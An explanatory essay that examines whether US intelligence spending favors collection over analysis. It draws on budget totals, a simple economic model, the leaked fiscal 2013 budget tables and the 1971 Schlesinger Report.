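# Why intelligence budgets favor collection over analysis

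## How intelligence money is divided and what would count as a bias

Intelligence is information about foreign states, armed groups and other threats that government agencies collect and analyze to help officials and commanders make decisions. Some of the money pays for collection by satellites, listening stations, aircraft and informants. Much of the rest pays for the people and computers that make the collected information useful to a president or a general. In the United States, collection has long cost far more than analysis, and official reviewers have complained about the balance since 1971. It is hard to tell whether they were right, because a satellite would cost more than a room full of analysts even in a perfectly run agency. Banks that report suspicious payments face a similar question about how much to spend on recording information and how much on reading it, and organizations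 in which AI agents do most of the work may face it too.

### From a request to a sentence in a report

Suppose a White House official wants to know whether a foreign air force has moved bombers to a base near a border. *An Overview of the Intelligence Community* describes the route such a request takes. It is an appendix to the 1996 report of the Aspin-Brown Commission, which Congress had set up to review the intelligence agencies. Committees rank the request against others and, if they approve it, pass it to the agency that runs the right kind of sensor. For imagery, a special committee in 1996 met every day to choose the satellites' targets, a step called tasking, and could change them when something unexpected happened.

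A satellite then passes over the base and takes the picture. This step is collection, which means obtaining raw information by satellite, interception, sensor or human source. Besides pictures, agencies collect signals (communications, radar emissions, data transmissions), reports from informants, and technical measurements such as the distinctive traces of a nuclear explosion.

The satellite sends down a stream of data. Computers on the ground turn it into a picture, and a specialist counts eleven aircraft on the tarmac and identifies them as bombers. Both steps belong to processing and exploitation, which means turning raw data into a usable form. For an intercepted phone call, the equivalent steps are decryption and translation. The agencies then have what is more or less a fact, such as that eleven bombers were at this base on Tuesday morning.

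Analysis is judging what the fact means and writing it up for a decision-maker. Older documents call it production. An analyst compares the count with intercepts, informants' reports, newspapers and earlier pictures, and asks whether the bombers have come for an exercise, for an attack, or because workmen are resurfacing their home runway. The answer may be a single sentence, such as "The aircraft are probably there for the annual exercise and will leave within two weeks." Dissemination is getting that sentence to the official through a daily publication, a briefing, a secure telephone call or a searchable database. The official may then ask for more, which starts the cycle again.

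Agencies have a shorthand, TPED, for tasking, processing, exploitation and dissemination. It covers everything needed to use a satellite's pictures apart from the satellite.

In practice, the stages overlap. According to *An Overview of the Intelligence Community*, analysts at the collecting agency typically process the material, judge its relevance and report it to the customer and to colleagues elsewhere who combine all the sources. So the specialist who counts the bombers may be called an analyst but still be doing exploitation in the sense given above. Any figure for spending on "analysis" depends on whether the budget office counts such work as analysis or exploitation.

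Five agencies do most of the work that matters here. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Programs, Management, and Enduring Issues*, which Congress's own research staff published in 2016, describes their roles roughly as follows:

- The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) buys and operates spy satellites and their ground stations.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and processes communications and other signals, and protects the government's own.
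- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), called the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) until 2003, interprets satellite imagery and supplies maps and other geographic products.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs informants and covert operations, and is also the largest producer of all-source analysis for the president, Congress and senior policymakers.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) writes analysis for commanders, the armed services and national policymakers.

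The picture of the bombers therefore passes through at least three organizations. An NRO satellite takes it, NGA staff read it, and somebody at the CIA or the DIA explains it. The NRO buys the satellite but does not employ most of the people who work on its pictures.

### The two budget programs

The United States divides its intelligence money between two programs. The Director of National Intelligence manages the National Intelligence Program, which serves national decision-makers and funds all of the CIA and the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA. An under secretary at the Pentagon manages the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that an activity belongs mainly to the national program if it supports more than one department, as satellite imagery does. An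 activity that meets a need unique to the military belongs mainly to the military program.

The line between the national and military programs is not fixed. The same report on a building and its occupants can inform a strategy paper and a raid, and the Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that a program might be labeled national one year and military the next. The heads of the NRO, NSA, NGA and DIA each manage money from both programs, according to its *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024). Some spending falls outside both. The military program excludes equipment whose main purpose is not intelligence, such as the Reaper drone and the AWACS radar aircraft, even if it has a secondary intelligence use. The published totals therefore omit some hardware that collects information, which may make collection look a little smaller than it is.

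Congress appropriated $101.1 billion for intelligence in fiscal year 2025, with $73.3 billion for the national program and $27.8 billion for the military one. That is the last year with complete figures in *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a running table kept by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The military appropriation for 2026 was $30.9 billion, a figure released on October 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). Department of War is a secondary title that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. For 2027, the administration has requested $81.9 billion for the national program, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), and $50.0 billion for the military program, according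 to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

| Fiscal year | National, requested | National, appropriated | Military, requested | Military, appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73.4bn | $73.3bn | $28.2bn | $27.8bn |
| 2026 | $81.9bn | – | $33.6bn | $30.9bn |
| 2027 | $81.9bn | – | $50.0bn | – |

*A dash means that none of these releases gives the figure.*

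The national request for 2027 is the same as the year before, while the military request is up by almost half. Some of that increase could be relabeling, since programs move between the two budgets. Congress may also appropriate less than requested, as it did for 2026, when it gave the military program $2.7 billion less than the Pentagon had asked for. In written testimony on the 2027 request, Hansell, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, puts space-based surveillance first in a list of "major investments", which hints at where the new money would go. But the order of the list doesn't establish how much of the budget each item would get, and many of the specifics are classified.

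ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) rules out disclosing any budget information beyond the total, except for unclassified appropriations, and the Pentagon takes the same position on the military intelligence program. The public therefore gets two appropriated totals a year, and neither shows how much went to collection, processing or analysis. The fullest modern breakdown is a leaked budget document for 2013, in which collection is the largest item.

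### Why a large collection share does not settle the matter

Suppose a satellite costs $1 billion and an analyst costs $200,000 a year, including office and equipment. A government that buys one satellite a year and employs 1,250 analysts then spends 80 percent of the money on collection and 20 percent on analysis. These shares reflect what satellites and analysts cost, not what they produce, so no one can tell from the split alone whether the government has too few analysts or too many.

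A budget should be judged by marginal return, the extra useful output from the next dollar spent on an activity. It is biased toward collection if a dollar spent there would yield more in processing or analysis. If the dollar would do equally well in either place, the budget is right, even if collection gets far more money.

A small model makes this precise. Let C be the share of the budget that goes to collection and A the share that goes to analysis, with processing counted under analysis for simplicity, so that C + A = 1. Let useful output be

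Output = C^a × A^(1−a)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponent a measures how heavily output depends on collection: one percent more collection raises output by about a percent, so with a = 0.8 by about 0.8 percent. Both inputs are indispensable. If either share is zero, so is output, which seems right for pictures without readers and readers without pictures.

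The marginal return on collection is a × Output / C, and the marginal return on analysis is (1−a) × Output / A. The best split makes the two equal, which happens when C = a, so collection should get the share a. The table compares an 80/20 split with an even one for three values of a.

| a | Output at 80/20 | Output at 50/50 | Effect of moving to 50/50 | Return on a dollar of analysis at 80/20, as a multiple of a dollar of collection |
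|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.606 | 0.500 | −17.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.528 | 0.500 | −5.3% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | +25% | 4.0 |

If a is 0.8, the 80/20 split is the best available, and dividing the money equally would cut output by about a sixth. If a is 0.5, dividing the same budget equally would raise output by a quarter, because at 80/20 the next dollar would add four times as much output in analysis as in collection.

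Real disputes may well resemble the case of a = 0.7. The 80/20 split is then biased toward collection, since a dollar of analysis returns 1.7 times as much as a dollar of collection. The best split is 70/30, but it gains only a little under 3 percent over 80/20, so a modest bias may do little harm. An even split would be worse than 80/20, and in this model it is better only when a is below about 0.66. Showing that analysis is short of money therefore does not show that it should get as much as collection.

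In this formula, the best share for collection does not depend on the price of satellites. If satellites double in price, a collection dollar buys half as much, but output falls by the same proportion at every split, so the best share is still a. On these assumptions, a high price does not justify a large share, and the government should buy fewer satellites. Anyone who defends the large share on grounds of cost therefore also has to argue that fewer satellites would not be enough. That is often plausible, because an incomplete satellite takes no pictures, and a fleet too small to pass over the air base every day will miss bombers that stay for one night.

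Nobody can look up the value of a, because useful output has no agreed unit and a probably varies with the question. Counting missile silos depends mostly on having the pictures, while working out what a foreign leader intends depends much more on judgment. The model is a way of stating the disagreement, so evidence about real budgets has to come from elsewhere.

### Evidence that would reveal a bias

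The most direct evidence of a bias would be usable material that nobody examined. The review rate, the share of collected or logged items that a person examines, is a starting point, but a low rate doesn't establish a bias by itself. Many pictures show cloud, or the same empty runway as the day before. Software may have sorted the material before any person saw it. An unexamined picture can also become useful later, when a site becomes suspicious and analysts want to know what stood there two years earlier. The case for a bias is strong if a sample of the unexamined material contains things that analysts needed at the time and would have reported, because additional spending on review would then have produced useful intelligence.

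A government can also buy collection with no plan to use it. If an agency orders a satellite before anyone has worked out who will process its pictures and how to fund that work, it cannot have weighed the return on the whole purchase. The present budget process offers some protection because it routinely includes independent estimates of total life cycle cost for major systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. How much protection depends on whether the estimates include the people who interpret the pictures or only the satellite and its ground station. A late plan can be innocent, since satellites take years to build and an agency can hire people and write software in the meantime. It would be stronger evidence of bias if the pictures were about to arrive and the money to use them was still missing.

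Whether the split counts as a bias also depends on whether anyone studied the trade-off. Officials who compared another satellite with another thousand analysts and chose the satellite deserve some benefit of the doubt, because they know things that outsiders do not, but the split deserves much less if no one made the comparison and it came from habit or bargaining. The way the agencies organize themselves gives some reason to suspect that no one did. In 1996, according to *An Overview of the Intelligence Community*, each collection discipline had its own structure for turning requirements into collection, but only "a minimal effort" went into managing analysis centrally. Agencies mostly ran their own analysis, and analysts kept track of one another's work informally. In 2024, the Congressional Research Service described the national program's budget as generally built around capabilities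 such as cryptology, reconnaissance and signals collection. Headings like these make it easier to compare one collection program with another than to compare collection with analysis.

However, the current process provides for continuous evaluation and for what officials call major issue studies, on questions that involve several agencies. A comparison of collection with analysis could exist but be classified. If no such study exists, that shows only that nobody checked the split. The split could still be right by luck, or years of argument could have made it roughly right.

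Evidence against a bias toward collection would include analysts running short of material, or important questions staying open because no sensor covered the target. An agency in that position should spend more on collection, even if collection already takes four dollars in every five.

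## The leaked 2013 budget: how much went to each activity

On August 29, 2013, The Washington Post published part of a top-secret budget summary that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given to its reporters. The published tables are the fullest public account of how the United States divides its intelligence money among collection, processing and analysis. Excluding overheads, collection got about twice as much as processing and analysis combined. The CIA accounts for much of that imbalance, which suggests that the price of satellites alone doesn't explain it.

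### What the document is

The summary is the first volume of the budget request that the Director of National Intelligence sent to the House and Senate intelligence committees in February 2012, for the fiscal year beginning that October. It has 178 pages and covers only the National Intelligence Program. Post reporters Barton Gellman and Greg Miller wrote, in an article carried by the Press Herald, that the newspaper was publishing only summary tables and charts because the rest contained sensitive details throughout. The copy in the Snowden Archive, catalogued as ODNI's *FY2013 Congressional Budget Justification* (2012), has 43 pages.

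ODNI (2012) had already announced the $52.6 billion total on February 13, 2012, but refused to disclose anything about particular agencies or programs. The leak added that detail, which had little precedent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013), a House committee accidentally published some budget data in 1994, including the totals for national and military intelligence and the size of the CIA's budget.

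The figures are what the agencies requested, and they probably spent less because automatic budget cuts, known as sequestration, took effect during the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending and Appropriations* reports that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said the cuts would take about 7 percent, or roughly $4 billion, from the national program. The paper appeared three weeks after the leak but does not discuss the leaked details because they were still classified.

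### The split by activity

The Post sorted the request into four categories. According to DeSilver, a writer at the Pew Research Center, collection received $25.3 billion, management, facilities and support more than $14 billion, and processing and exploitation and analysis more than $6 billion each. Those amounts add up to $51.3 billion, which leaves $1.3 billion of the total to be spread over the last three categories, so each category's share is known to within a few percentage points.

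| Activity | Request | Share of total | Share without management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | $25.3bn | 48% | 66–68% |
| Processing and exploitation | $6.0–7.3bn | 11–14% | 16–19% |
| Analysis | $6.0–7.3bn | 11–14% | 16–19% |
| Management, facilities and support | $14.0–15.3bn | 27–29% | – |

*Ranges calculated from the rounded amounts.*

So collection gets between $3.50 and $4.20 for every dollar of analysis. How lopsided that is depends partly on whether processing counts as analysis. If it does, as in the simple model of the previous section, the split is roughly two to one, which would be right if one percent more collection raised useful output by about two thirds of a percent.

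The summary also divides the same money by purpose, which is easy to confuse with the division by activity. The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden leaks again* reports that the largest purpose, providing "strategic intelligence and warning", takes 39 percent of the budget. That is about $20.5 billion, nearly three times the most that the analysis category can contain, so much of it must pay for collection and overheads. The article instead interprets the 39 percent as a lot of effort going into the predictions in the president's morning briefing.

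### Four agencies compared

The CIA asked for $14.7 billion. East Idaho News' *Classified US Intelligence 'Black Budget' Revealed*, a report from ABC News, breaks this down into $11.5 billion for collection, $1.8 billion for management, $1.1 billion for analysis and $387.3 million for processing and exploitation. The parts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. The CIA produces more all-source analysis than any other agency, but it planned to spend about 7 percent of its budget on analysis and more than ten times as much on collection.

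The NSA, by contrast, planned to spend more on processing and analyzing data than on collecting it. Of its $10.8 billion, $5.2 billion was for management, facilities and support, and $5.6 billion was for collecting, processing and analyzing data, according to the same report. The Daily Dot reported that $2.5 billion of the $5.6 billion was for collection, which leaves $3.1 billion for processing and analysis.

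| | Total | Collection | Processing and analysis | Management | Collection share without management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | $14.7bn | $11.5bn | $1.5bn | $1.8bn | 89% |
| NSA | $10.8bn | $2.5bn | $3.1bn | $5.2bn | 45% |
| Whole national program | $52.6bn | $25.3bn | $12.0–13.3bn | $14.0–15.3bn | 66–68% |

For the two agencies that handle satellite imagery, collection and analysis can be compared only by budget totals and headings. The National Reconnaissance Office asked for $10.3 billion. Its volume of the request, the *FY 2013 Congressional Budget Justification* (2012), was released in December 2012 with the dollar figures blacked out but the table of contents mostly intact. The table of contents lists imaging satellites, radar satellites, two families of signals satellites, relay communications and launches under collection. It also has a heading for processing and exploitation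 but none for analysis.

The geospatial program, which funds the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), accounted for 9 percent of the national request, according to Grandjean's *data visualization top secret us intelligence budget*, or about $4.7 billion. That is less than half of what the NRO asked for. The NGA's *FY 2013 Congressional Budget Justification* (2012), released in 2015 and also without amounts, does have an analysis heading, with projects for particular regions, cross-border threats and warning. Its collection heading consists largely of commercial imagery and geographic data. The NRO also builds the satellites that intercept signals, and much of that material goes to the NSA, so the NRO and NGA budgets can't be treated as the cost of collecting images and the cost of analyzing them.

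The CIA's $11.5 billion for collection was 45 percent of all the collection money in the program and more than the NRO's entire budget. Without the CIA, collection's share of the money, again leaving management aside, drops from about two thirds to between 54 and 57 percent. The largest block of collection money in 2013 therefore went to an agency that specializes in recruiting informants and running operations, although the imbalance is usually described as satellites crowding out analysts. The CIA surely spent some of the $11.5 billion on equipment, but the published totals don't show how much.

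### What the headings contain

The CIA's collection figure includes money for covert action. The official heading is "Collection & Operations", and Schwellenbach (2013), in *Whistleblower Reveals U.S. Spy Agencies' Secret Budget*, notes that it funded the agency's paramilitary and other covert operations, including drones in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Killing a militant or sabotaging a computer network may yield some information, but that is not the main reason for doing it. The Federation of American Scientists gives the covert action request as about $2.6 billion. The headline figure therefore overstates collection, but not by much. Removing the whole amount lowers the CIA's collection share from 89 to 86 percent, and the share for the national program to between 63 and 65 percent.

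Other errors understate spending on collection. The NRO's processing heading includes command and control, mission control and the ground stations. Some of that work turns signals into usable data, but much of it is steering and instructing satellites, which could collect nothing without it. A stricter accounting would count a good part of this money as collection.

The CIA's $387.3 million for processing is probably the same money as the $387 million that the Federation of American Scientists reports as the total request for open-source intelligence, which draws on newspapers, broadcasts and other public material. If so, the CIA's processing category consists entirely of open-source work, part of which is gathering raw information. The figure would then exclude what the agency spends on translating intercepted documents or sorting through captured hard drives, which must be counted under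 another heading.

The analysis category also includes some exploitation. At the NGA it covers the specialists who study satellite pictures. They may count the bombers on a runway, which is exploitation, and also judge why the bombers are there, which is analysis, but the NGA's budget has no obvious way to separate the two tasks. Spending on analysis in the narrow sense could therefore be well below $6 billion. However, some analysts in the collecting agencies may be budgeted under operations or processing, and nobody outside government can say how many.

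Management is the largest unknown. Grandjean describes the category as including decisions about issues and tasks, so it seems to contain tasking. The agencies' own volumes list computer systems and research separately, so the Post must have folded them into its four categories, most likely into management. The Daily Dot supposes that the NSA's share included the Utah Data Center, a storage site then nearing completion. Storing intercepted data is arguably a cost of collection, while the NGA's research into helping analysts cope with growing volumes of imagery is a cost of analysis. Collection's share of the total would stay at 48 percent if none of the management money served collection, and rise to 75 to 77 percent if all of it did.

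Projects can also change category while the work stays the same. In the 2013 request, the NGA moved an entire project, which sets government-wide policy and standards for geographic intelligence, from "Enterprise Management" to "Mission Management/Tasking". This probably didn't affect the Post's four categories, since both headings look like management. But comparing these headings across years would make the move look like a change in priorities.

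The leaked budget leaves out the Military Intelligence Program. The Congressional Research Service puts the program's 2013 request at $19.2 billion, more than a quarter of the combined national and military total (the Post's article has $23 billion). The military program may pay for collection platforms that serve both commanders and national officials, so including it would probably raise collection's share. With all overheads included in the total, collection could make up anywhere from 35 percent of the combined request, if the military program bought no collection, to 62 percent, if it bought nothing else.

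Finally, these figures cover only one year. Satellite programs are expensive and their spending is irregular, so a request made in a year of heavy construction will look different from one made between orders. The fiscal 2013 request was also 2.4 percent below the previous year's.

Some of these corrections would narrow the gap between collection and analysis and others would widen it, and they are too uncertain to combine into a single figure. Only an unlikely combination of them would bring analysis close to collection in the national program. The categories are too imprecise to support a claim that collection takes exactly two thirds, or four fifths, of the money.

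### Gaps in collection

Parts of the document are evidence against the idea that the agencies had too much collection. Gellman and Miller report that it lists five "critical" gaps in what the United States knew about North Korea's nuclear and missile programs, and that analysts knew almost nothing about the intentions of its leader, Kim Jong Un. The governments of Iran, China and Russia were also difficult to penetrate.

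There are two reasons to treat these gaps with caution. First, the document is a request for money, and Gellman and Miller describe it as in effect a case against substantial cuts, so its writers had a motive to stress what they still lacked. Second, an agency could lack a source close to Kim while collecting far more telephone calls or pictures of deserts than it could use. The gaps are a decent argument for better-aimed collection, but a weaker one for a larger collection budget overall.

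### Growth since 2004

The tables also compare each agency's 2013 request with its 2004 budget. DeSilver reports that the CIA's budget grew by 56 percent and the geospatial program's by 108 percent, the largest rise among the major agencies. The NSA's grew by 53 percent, according to The Daily Dot. The budget of the agency responsible for interpreting images therefore grew about twice as fast as those of the CIA and the NSA, which suggests that this work was not simply neglected.

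But the percentage is high partly because the geospatial program was small to begin with. Working back from the 2013 figures, it grew by about $2.4 billion, from $2.3 billion to $4.7 billion, while the CIA grew by $5.3 billion and the NSA by $3.7 billion. Not all of the $2.4 billion went to analyzing images, either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Geospatial Intel Agency Releases Declassified Budget Docs* identifies two themes in an earlier set of the NGA's budget papers. One is the move to a new headquarters at Fort Belvoir, and the other is the growing use of commercial satellite imagery, which partly means buying more images.

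Fast growth also does not show that the level of funding was right by 2013. The NGA's own request refers to "rapidly growing data volumes from new sources", and if a budget doubles while the number of images triples, more images go unexamined. The growth may equally have made up for an earlier shortage, in which case a bias that existed in 2004 had shrunk by 2013. Either way, the rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the money always goes to new sensors and never to interpreters.

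The CIA's growth was part of a longer shift. The Hill's *CIA gets growing chunk of $53B ‘black budget’ for intelligence* reports that in 1994 the agency had $4.8 billion of a $43.4 billion budget (in 2012 dollars), or 11 percent, a smaller share than either the NSA or the NRO. By 2013 it had 28 percent, the largest share of any agency. Schwellenbach thinks the surge was probably due to paramilitary operations. If the $2.6 billion for covert action covers those operations, they would explain only about half of the increase since 2004, even if spending on them had started from zero. More staff would account for some of the rest. An AFP report in SecurityWeek puts the agency's workforce at 21,575, over 25 percent more than a decade earlier, but the budget grew about twice as fast.

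### Later figures

More of the document has come out since 2013, all of it about fiscal 2013. The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) is a single page with one of the NSA's performance measures, and The Intercept's *Medical Intelligence in Black Budget FY 2013 Volume 3* comes from the volume on the General Defense Intelligence Program. In March 2016 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (2016) answered a request for the unclassified parts of its fiscal 2014 budget book. The Federation of American Scientists keeps an index of official releases that includes redacted budget books for the military program from 2007 to 2010.

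No breakdown of spending by activity for a later year appears to be public, and ODNI still refuses to release one. The national program's budget request has since grown by more than half, before adjusting for inflation, so applying the 2013 shares to the present budget assumes that the new money was divided in the same proportions.

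## The 1971 Schlesinger Report: the first official diagnosis

The leaked tables show how the money was divided in 2013 but not why. James Schlesinger, an economist at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had offered an explanation in OMB's *A Review of the Intelligence Community* (1971), a top-secret study he prepared with the staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy committee. In the study, better known as the Schlesinger Report, he argued that the agencies competed with one another mainly by collecting, that nobody above them had the authority to stop it, and that analysis suffered as a result.

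### Why Nixon wanted a review

In July 1970 President Richard Nixon told his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, that the country spent about $6 billion a year on intelligence and deserved much more for its money. The minutes are in *The Intelligence Community and the White House*, a part of the State Department's published record of the period that also includes the Schlesinger Report. Nixon was angriest about Sihanoukville, a Cambodian port that communist forces in Vietnam had used to bring in far more supplies than the agencies had estimated. He also complained that analysts who had been wrong before now wrote reports too bland to mean anything.

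By December Nixon wanted a large cut. OMB's staff listed possible reductions but did not recommend them, because they believed better management would improve the product within the planned budget. Wayne Smith, who ran program analysis at the National Security Council, wrote in a memorandum that Schlesinger was the strongest supporter of this view. Smith urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to prevent an arbitrary cut, and added that a study of how the agencies were organized was long overdue.

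The report therefore came out of a budget dispute. Schlesinger's team worked for a president who wanted savings, so they had some motive to find waste, and the most expensive programs were the obvious place to look.

Complaints about too much collection predated the Schlesinger Report. In July 1970, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a commission on the Defense Department, reported being told that the system collected far more than anyone could competently process or evaluate. But the panel considered the substance of intelligence outside its charter and did not say whether the complaint was justified.

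### Rising cost and a disappointing product

Schlesinger and his colleagues began with "two disturbing phenomena": the rise in the agencies' size and cost, and an apparent failure to improve the scope and quality of the product to match. They wrote that the cost had "almost doubled" in a decade, a phrase that is visible in one declassified copy of OMB's report but censored in others. By 1971, however, the budget had fallen over the previous two years in both current and constant dollars.

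The Schlesinger Report made an exception for satellite photography, which had greatly improved what the United States knew about the military capabilities of its potential enemies. Other kinds of collection had also expanded, but without a similar gain in understanding the intentions, doctrines and politics of foreign governments. This fits the idea that the best split between collection and analysis depends on the question. But the report still included photography in its general complaint that more raw material had become a substitute for better analysis.

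As evidence of the weak product, OMB listed several unpleasant possibilities that the agencies had tended to overlook:

- North Vietnam might be moving supplies through Sihanoukville on a large scale.
- The Soviet Union might keep building its large SS-9 missile, and might fit it with several warheads that could strike separate targets.
- The Soviet Union might be willing to invade Czechoslovakia, as it did in 1968.
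- It might also be willing to put forces into the Middle East.

The White House papers in *The Intelligence Community and the White House* suggest that these failures had different causes. On the Soviet warheads, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig wrote in December 1970 that the CIA had been unable or unwilling to grapple with data it already had. He blamed this failure of analysis, and similar cases, on analysts' policy preconceptions and thought the only solution might be to reassign some of them. A larger budget for analysis would not obviously have helped. On Sihanoukville, Kissinger told Nixon in January 1971 that both collection and analysis had been deficient. The list of failures is decent evidence that the intelligence was poor, but it doesn't establish that money had gone to the wrong activity.

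### How the incentives were supposed to work

The report's explanation begins with new technology. Laws and directives from the late 1940s and early 1950s had assigned informants to the CIA, communications to the NSA, and military intelligence to the armed services. Neither satellites nor equipment for intercepting the signals that missiles transmit during tests fit these categories, so several agencies pursued the same work. The CIA and the Defense Department both flew aircraft that took photographs, and some aircraft competed with satellites in collecting electronic signals. When a system became too old for national use, a military command often took it over, even if it duplicated another or collected little of value.

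According to OMB, each agency saw keeping and enlarging its collection as the main way to survive and gain strength. Such an agency has every reason to assume that a gap in knowledge calls for more data. If the White House complains that an estimate of Soviet missiles is vague, the agency can use the complaint to argue for another satellite with a better sensor. Schlesinger and his colleagues added that people seldom asked whether a further reduction in uncertainty was worth its cost, and that the agencies neglected possible trade-offs between collection and analysis. If they were right, nobody had made the comparison needed to justify how the budget was split between the two.

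The people who used intelligence didn't restrain the agencies either. They treated it as a free good, so they asked for more than the agencies could supply and didn't set priorities. Some later reformers wanted to charge for intelligence for this reason. Analysts who don't know what they will be asked next have reason to request data on everything. Without priorities to guide them, the collectors aimed for quantity.

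The United States Intelligence Board, a committee of the agencies' chiefs, was in a position to set priorities, but the collectors and producers who dominated it avoided awkward questions about one another's programs. Its list of collection requirements combined all requests, new and old, so officials could justify almost any program as meeting one. Senior policymakers had no seat on the board. In 1970, the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel had similarly found that intelligence officials assigned collection requirements almost entirely among themselves.

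The chairman of the board was the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and was nominally in charge of all the agencies. In a covering memorandum, Kissinger and George Shultz, the head of OMB, told Nixon that the Director had direct control of only 15 percent of the intelligence budget and the Defense Department held the other 85 percent. These figures show who held the money, not how it was split between collection and analysis, since the CIA had large collection programs of its own and the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote analysis. The report did give the share of the 1972 budget that would go to collection, but that figure is still blacked out in the declassified copy of OMB's text that contains the sentence.

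Secrecy also protected duplication, since special clearances hid competing systems from the officials who might have compared them.

Analysts had more data than they could handle and weak career incentives, even at the CIA. Many had to become supervisors to win promotion. They were supposed to tell the collectors what to look for, but in practice the collectors and their technology determined what the analysts worked on. OMB concluded that under these conditions hypotheses hardened into dogma and nobody looked for data to test them.

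### How good the evidence was

The argument is plausible, and its parts reinforce one another, but it is mostly the judgment of well-informed officials and contains little measurement. The declassified main text has no figure for how much material went unexamined, which would have been the most direct evidence of a bias. The Schlesinger Report concedes that linking changes in particular programs to better performance would be hard even if someone knew how to measure the benefits of intelligence.

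Other papers from the time describe a small case that roughly fits Schlesinger's account of how collection programs survived. In early 1970 Nixon asked for fewer military attachés, the officers at embassies who report on foreign armed forces, because he found their intelligence "pretty thin". The Defense Department replied that collection became more important as the United States reduced its forces abroad. Kissinger acknowledged that much of the attachés' material seemed of marginal value to decision-makers, but he advised Nixon to suspend further cuts, and Nixon agreed. However, the number of attachés had already fallen by 46 percent since 1965, so collection programs did not always escape cuts.

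A second case is the national estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental attack. Kissinger's staff disliked the 1969 version and visited CIA offices repeatedly in early 1970 to explain what they wanted, including alternative hypotheses and open disagreement between agencies. The next version came out in November 1970. On March 8, 1971, two days before the date on the Schlesinger Report, Nixon wrote to congratulate the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, on the considerably improved estimate. He particularly liked its clear arguments over disputed points and its alternative models of future Soviet forces.

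The episode supports the claim that analysts do better when users say what they need. It also shows that the product could improve without a new intelligence chief and, as far as the correspondence indicates, without a larger budget. But the process took a lot of time, and Smith told Kissinger that his staff could do this only for selected issues, which is perhaps why the authors wanted a more permanent arrangement.

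### Three possible chiefs

Most of the report is about who should be in charge. OMB set out three options for a stronger leader:

- A Director of National Intelligence would receive most of the intelligence budget directly. This official would control the major collection systems and research, run the main center for analysis and keep the CIA's responsibility for covert action. The Defense Department would keep only selected systems for the direct support of its forces.
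- A Director of Central Intelligence with a strong presidential mandate would review every agency's budget and present a single one to the White House. The CIA's analysts would stay with the Director, while most of its collectors would move to a new agency. The NSA, the NRO and the Defense Intelligence Agency would remain where they were.
- A Coordinator of National Intelligence would oversee the agencies from the White House, speak for the users and criticize the product, but would have no direct control over money.

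The Schlesinger Report considered the first option the most promising because one person could choose between competing systems and see what each contributed. It would also need major legislation and provoke the Defense Department. The second would be easier to carry out, but its Director would have to rely on persuasion and budget reviews. The third would spare Nixon several bureaucratic battles but probably save little.

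The Schlesinger Report also warned that the first option might leave collectors as dominant over analysts and users as before. It did not explain why, but the reason is probably the one it gave for doubting that the existing Director could be wholly objective about collection, which was that the CIA ran its own collection programs. A Director of National Intelligence would own nearly all the big programs, and so would have more to defend. Central control could stop two agencies from buying the same aircraft but still give the winning agency money that analysis could have used better.

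The expected savings came mainly from collection. For analysis, the report has a separate list of steps, all "comparatively inexpensive":

- Give users a formal voice, perhaps through a high-level council.
- Set up sections to check the quality of finished intelligence.
- Strengthen rival centers of analysis, especially the Defense Intelligence Agency, so that the CIA has competition.
- Bring in outsiders to review the agencies' main hypotheses and methods.
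- Create a national group to make net assessments, which compare American forces with those of other countries.
- Let good analysts earn promotion without becoming supervisors.
- Spend more on research into methods of analysis.

If steps this cheap would noticeably improve the product, the budget was probably biased toward collection. But several of the steps cost almost nothing, so analysis may have lacked attention more than money. The Schlesinger Report did not say how much more money analysis should receive, and called it premature to recommend detailed measures.

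### The CIA's reply and the other objections

Helms gave Schlesinger the CIA's written comments on April 20, 1971. In the comments, attached to a copy of OMB's report, the CIA accepted that there was a valid case for examining the agencies' cost and quality. It agreed that the largest improvements could come from better control of resources, but attributed the failure to control them to a missing mandate. The law and presidential directives had given the Director authority to coordinate the substance of intelligence but had not addressed his role in managing resources.

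The CIA objected mainly to splitting the agency. The Schlesinger Report suggested that separating analysts from collectors could make the Director more objective. The CIA called this a great mistake because its analysts benefited from working close to the collectors, and it thought simpler administrative measures could guard against bias. It also feared that legislation would start a fight in Congress that could damage the whole intelligence effort, so it preferred a variant that Nixon could adopt on his own authority. It largely agreed with the report about the users of intelligence and welcomed a way to bring them closer to the process.

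The reply has some merit. An analyst who knows how a source works can judge its reports better, so separating analysis from collection could make analysis worse. But the CIA also stood to lose most of its operations under the second option, so its preference is not surprising. Schlesinger told Shultz in May that Helms, who was then Director, endorsed a stronger Director with more influence over the Defense Department's resources, but wanted to keep the CIA intact.

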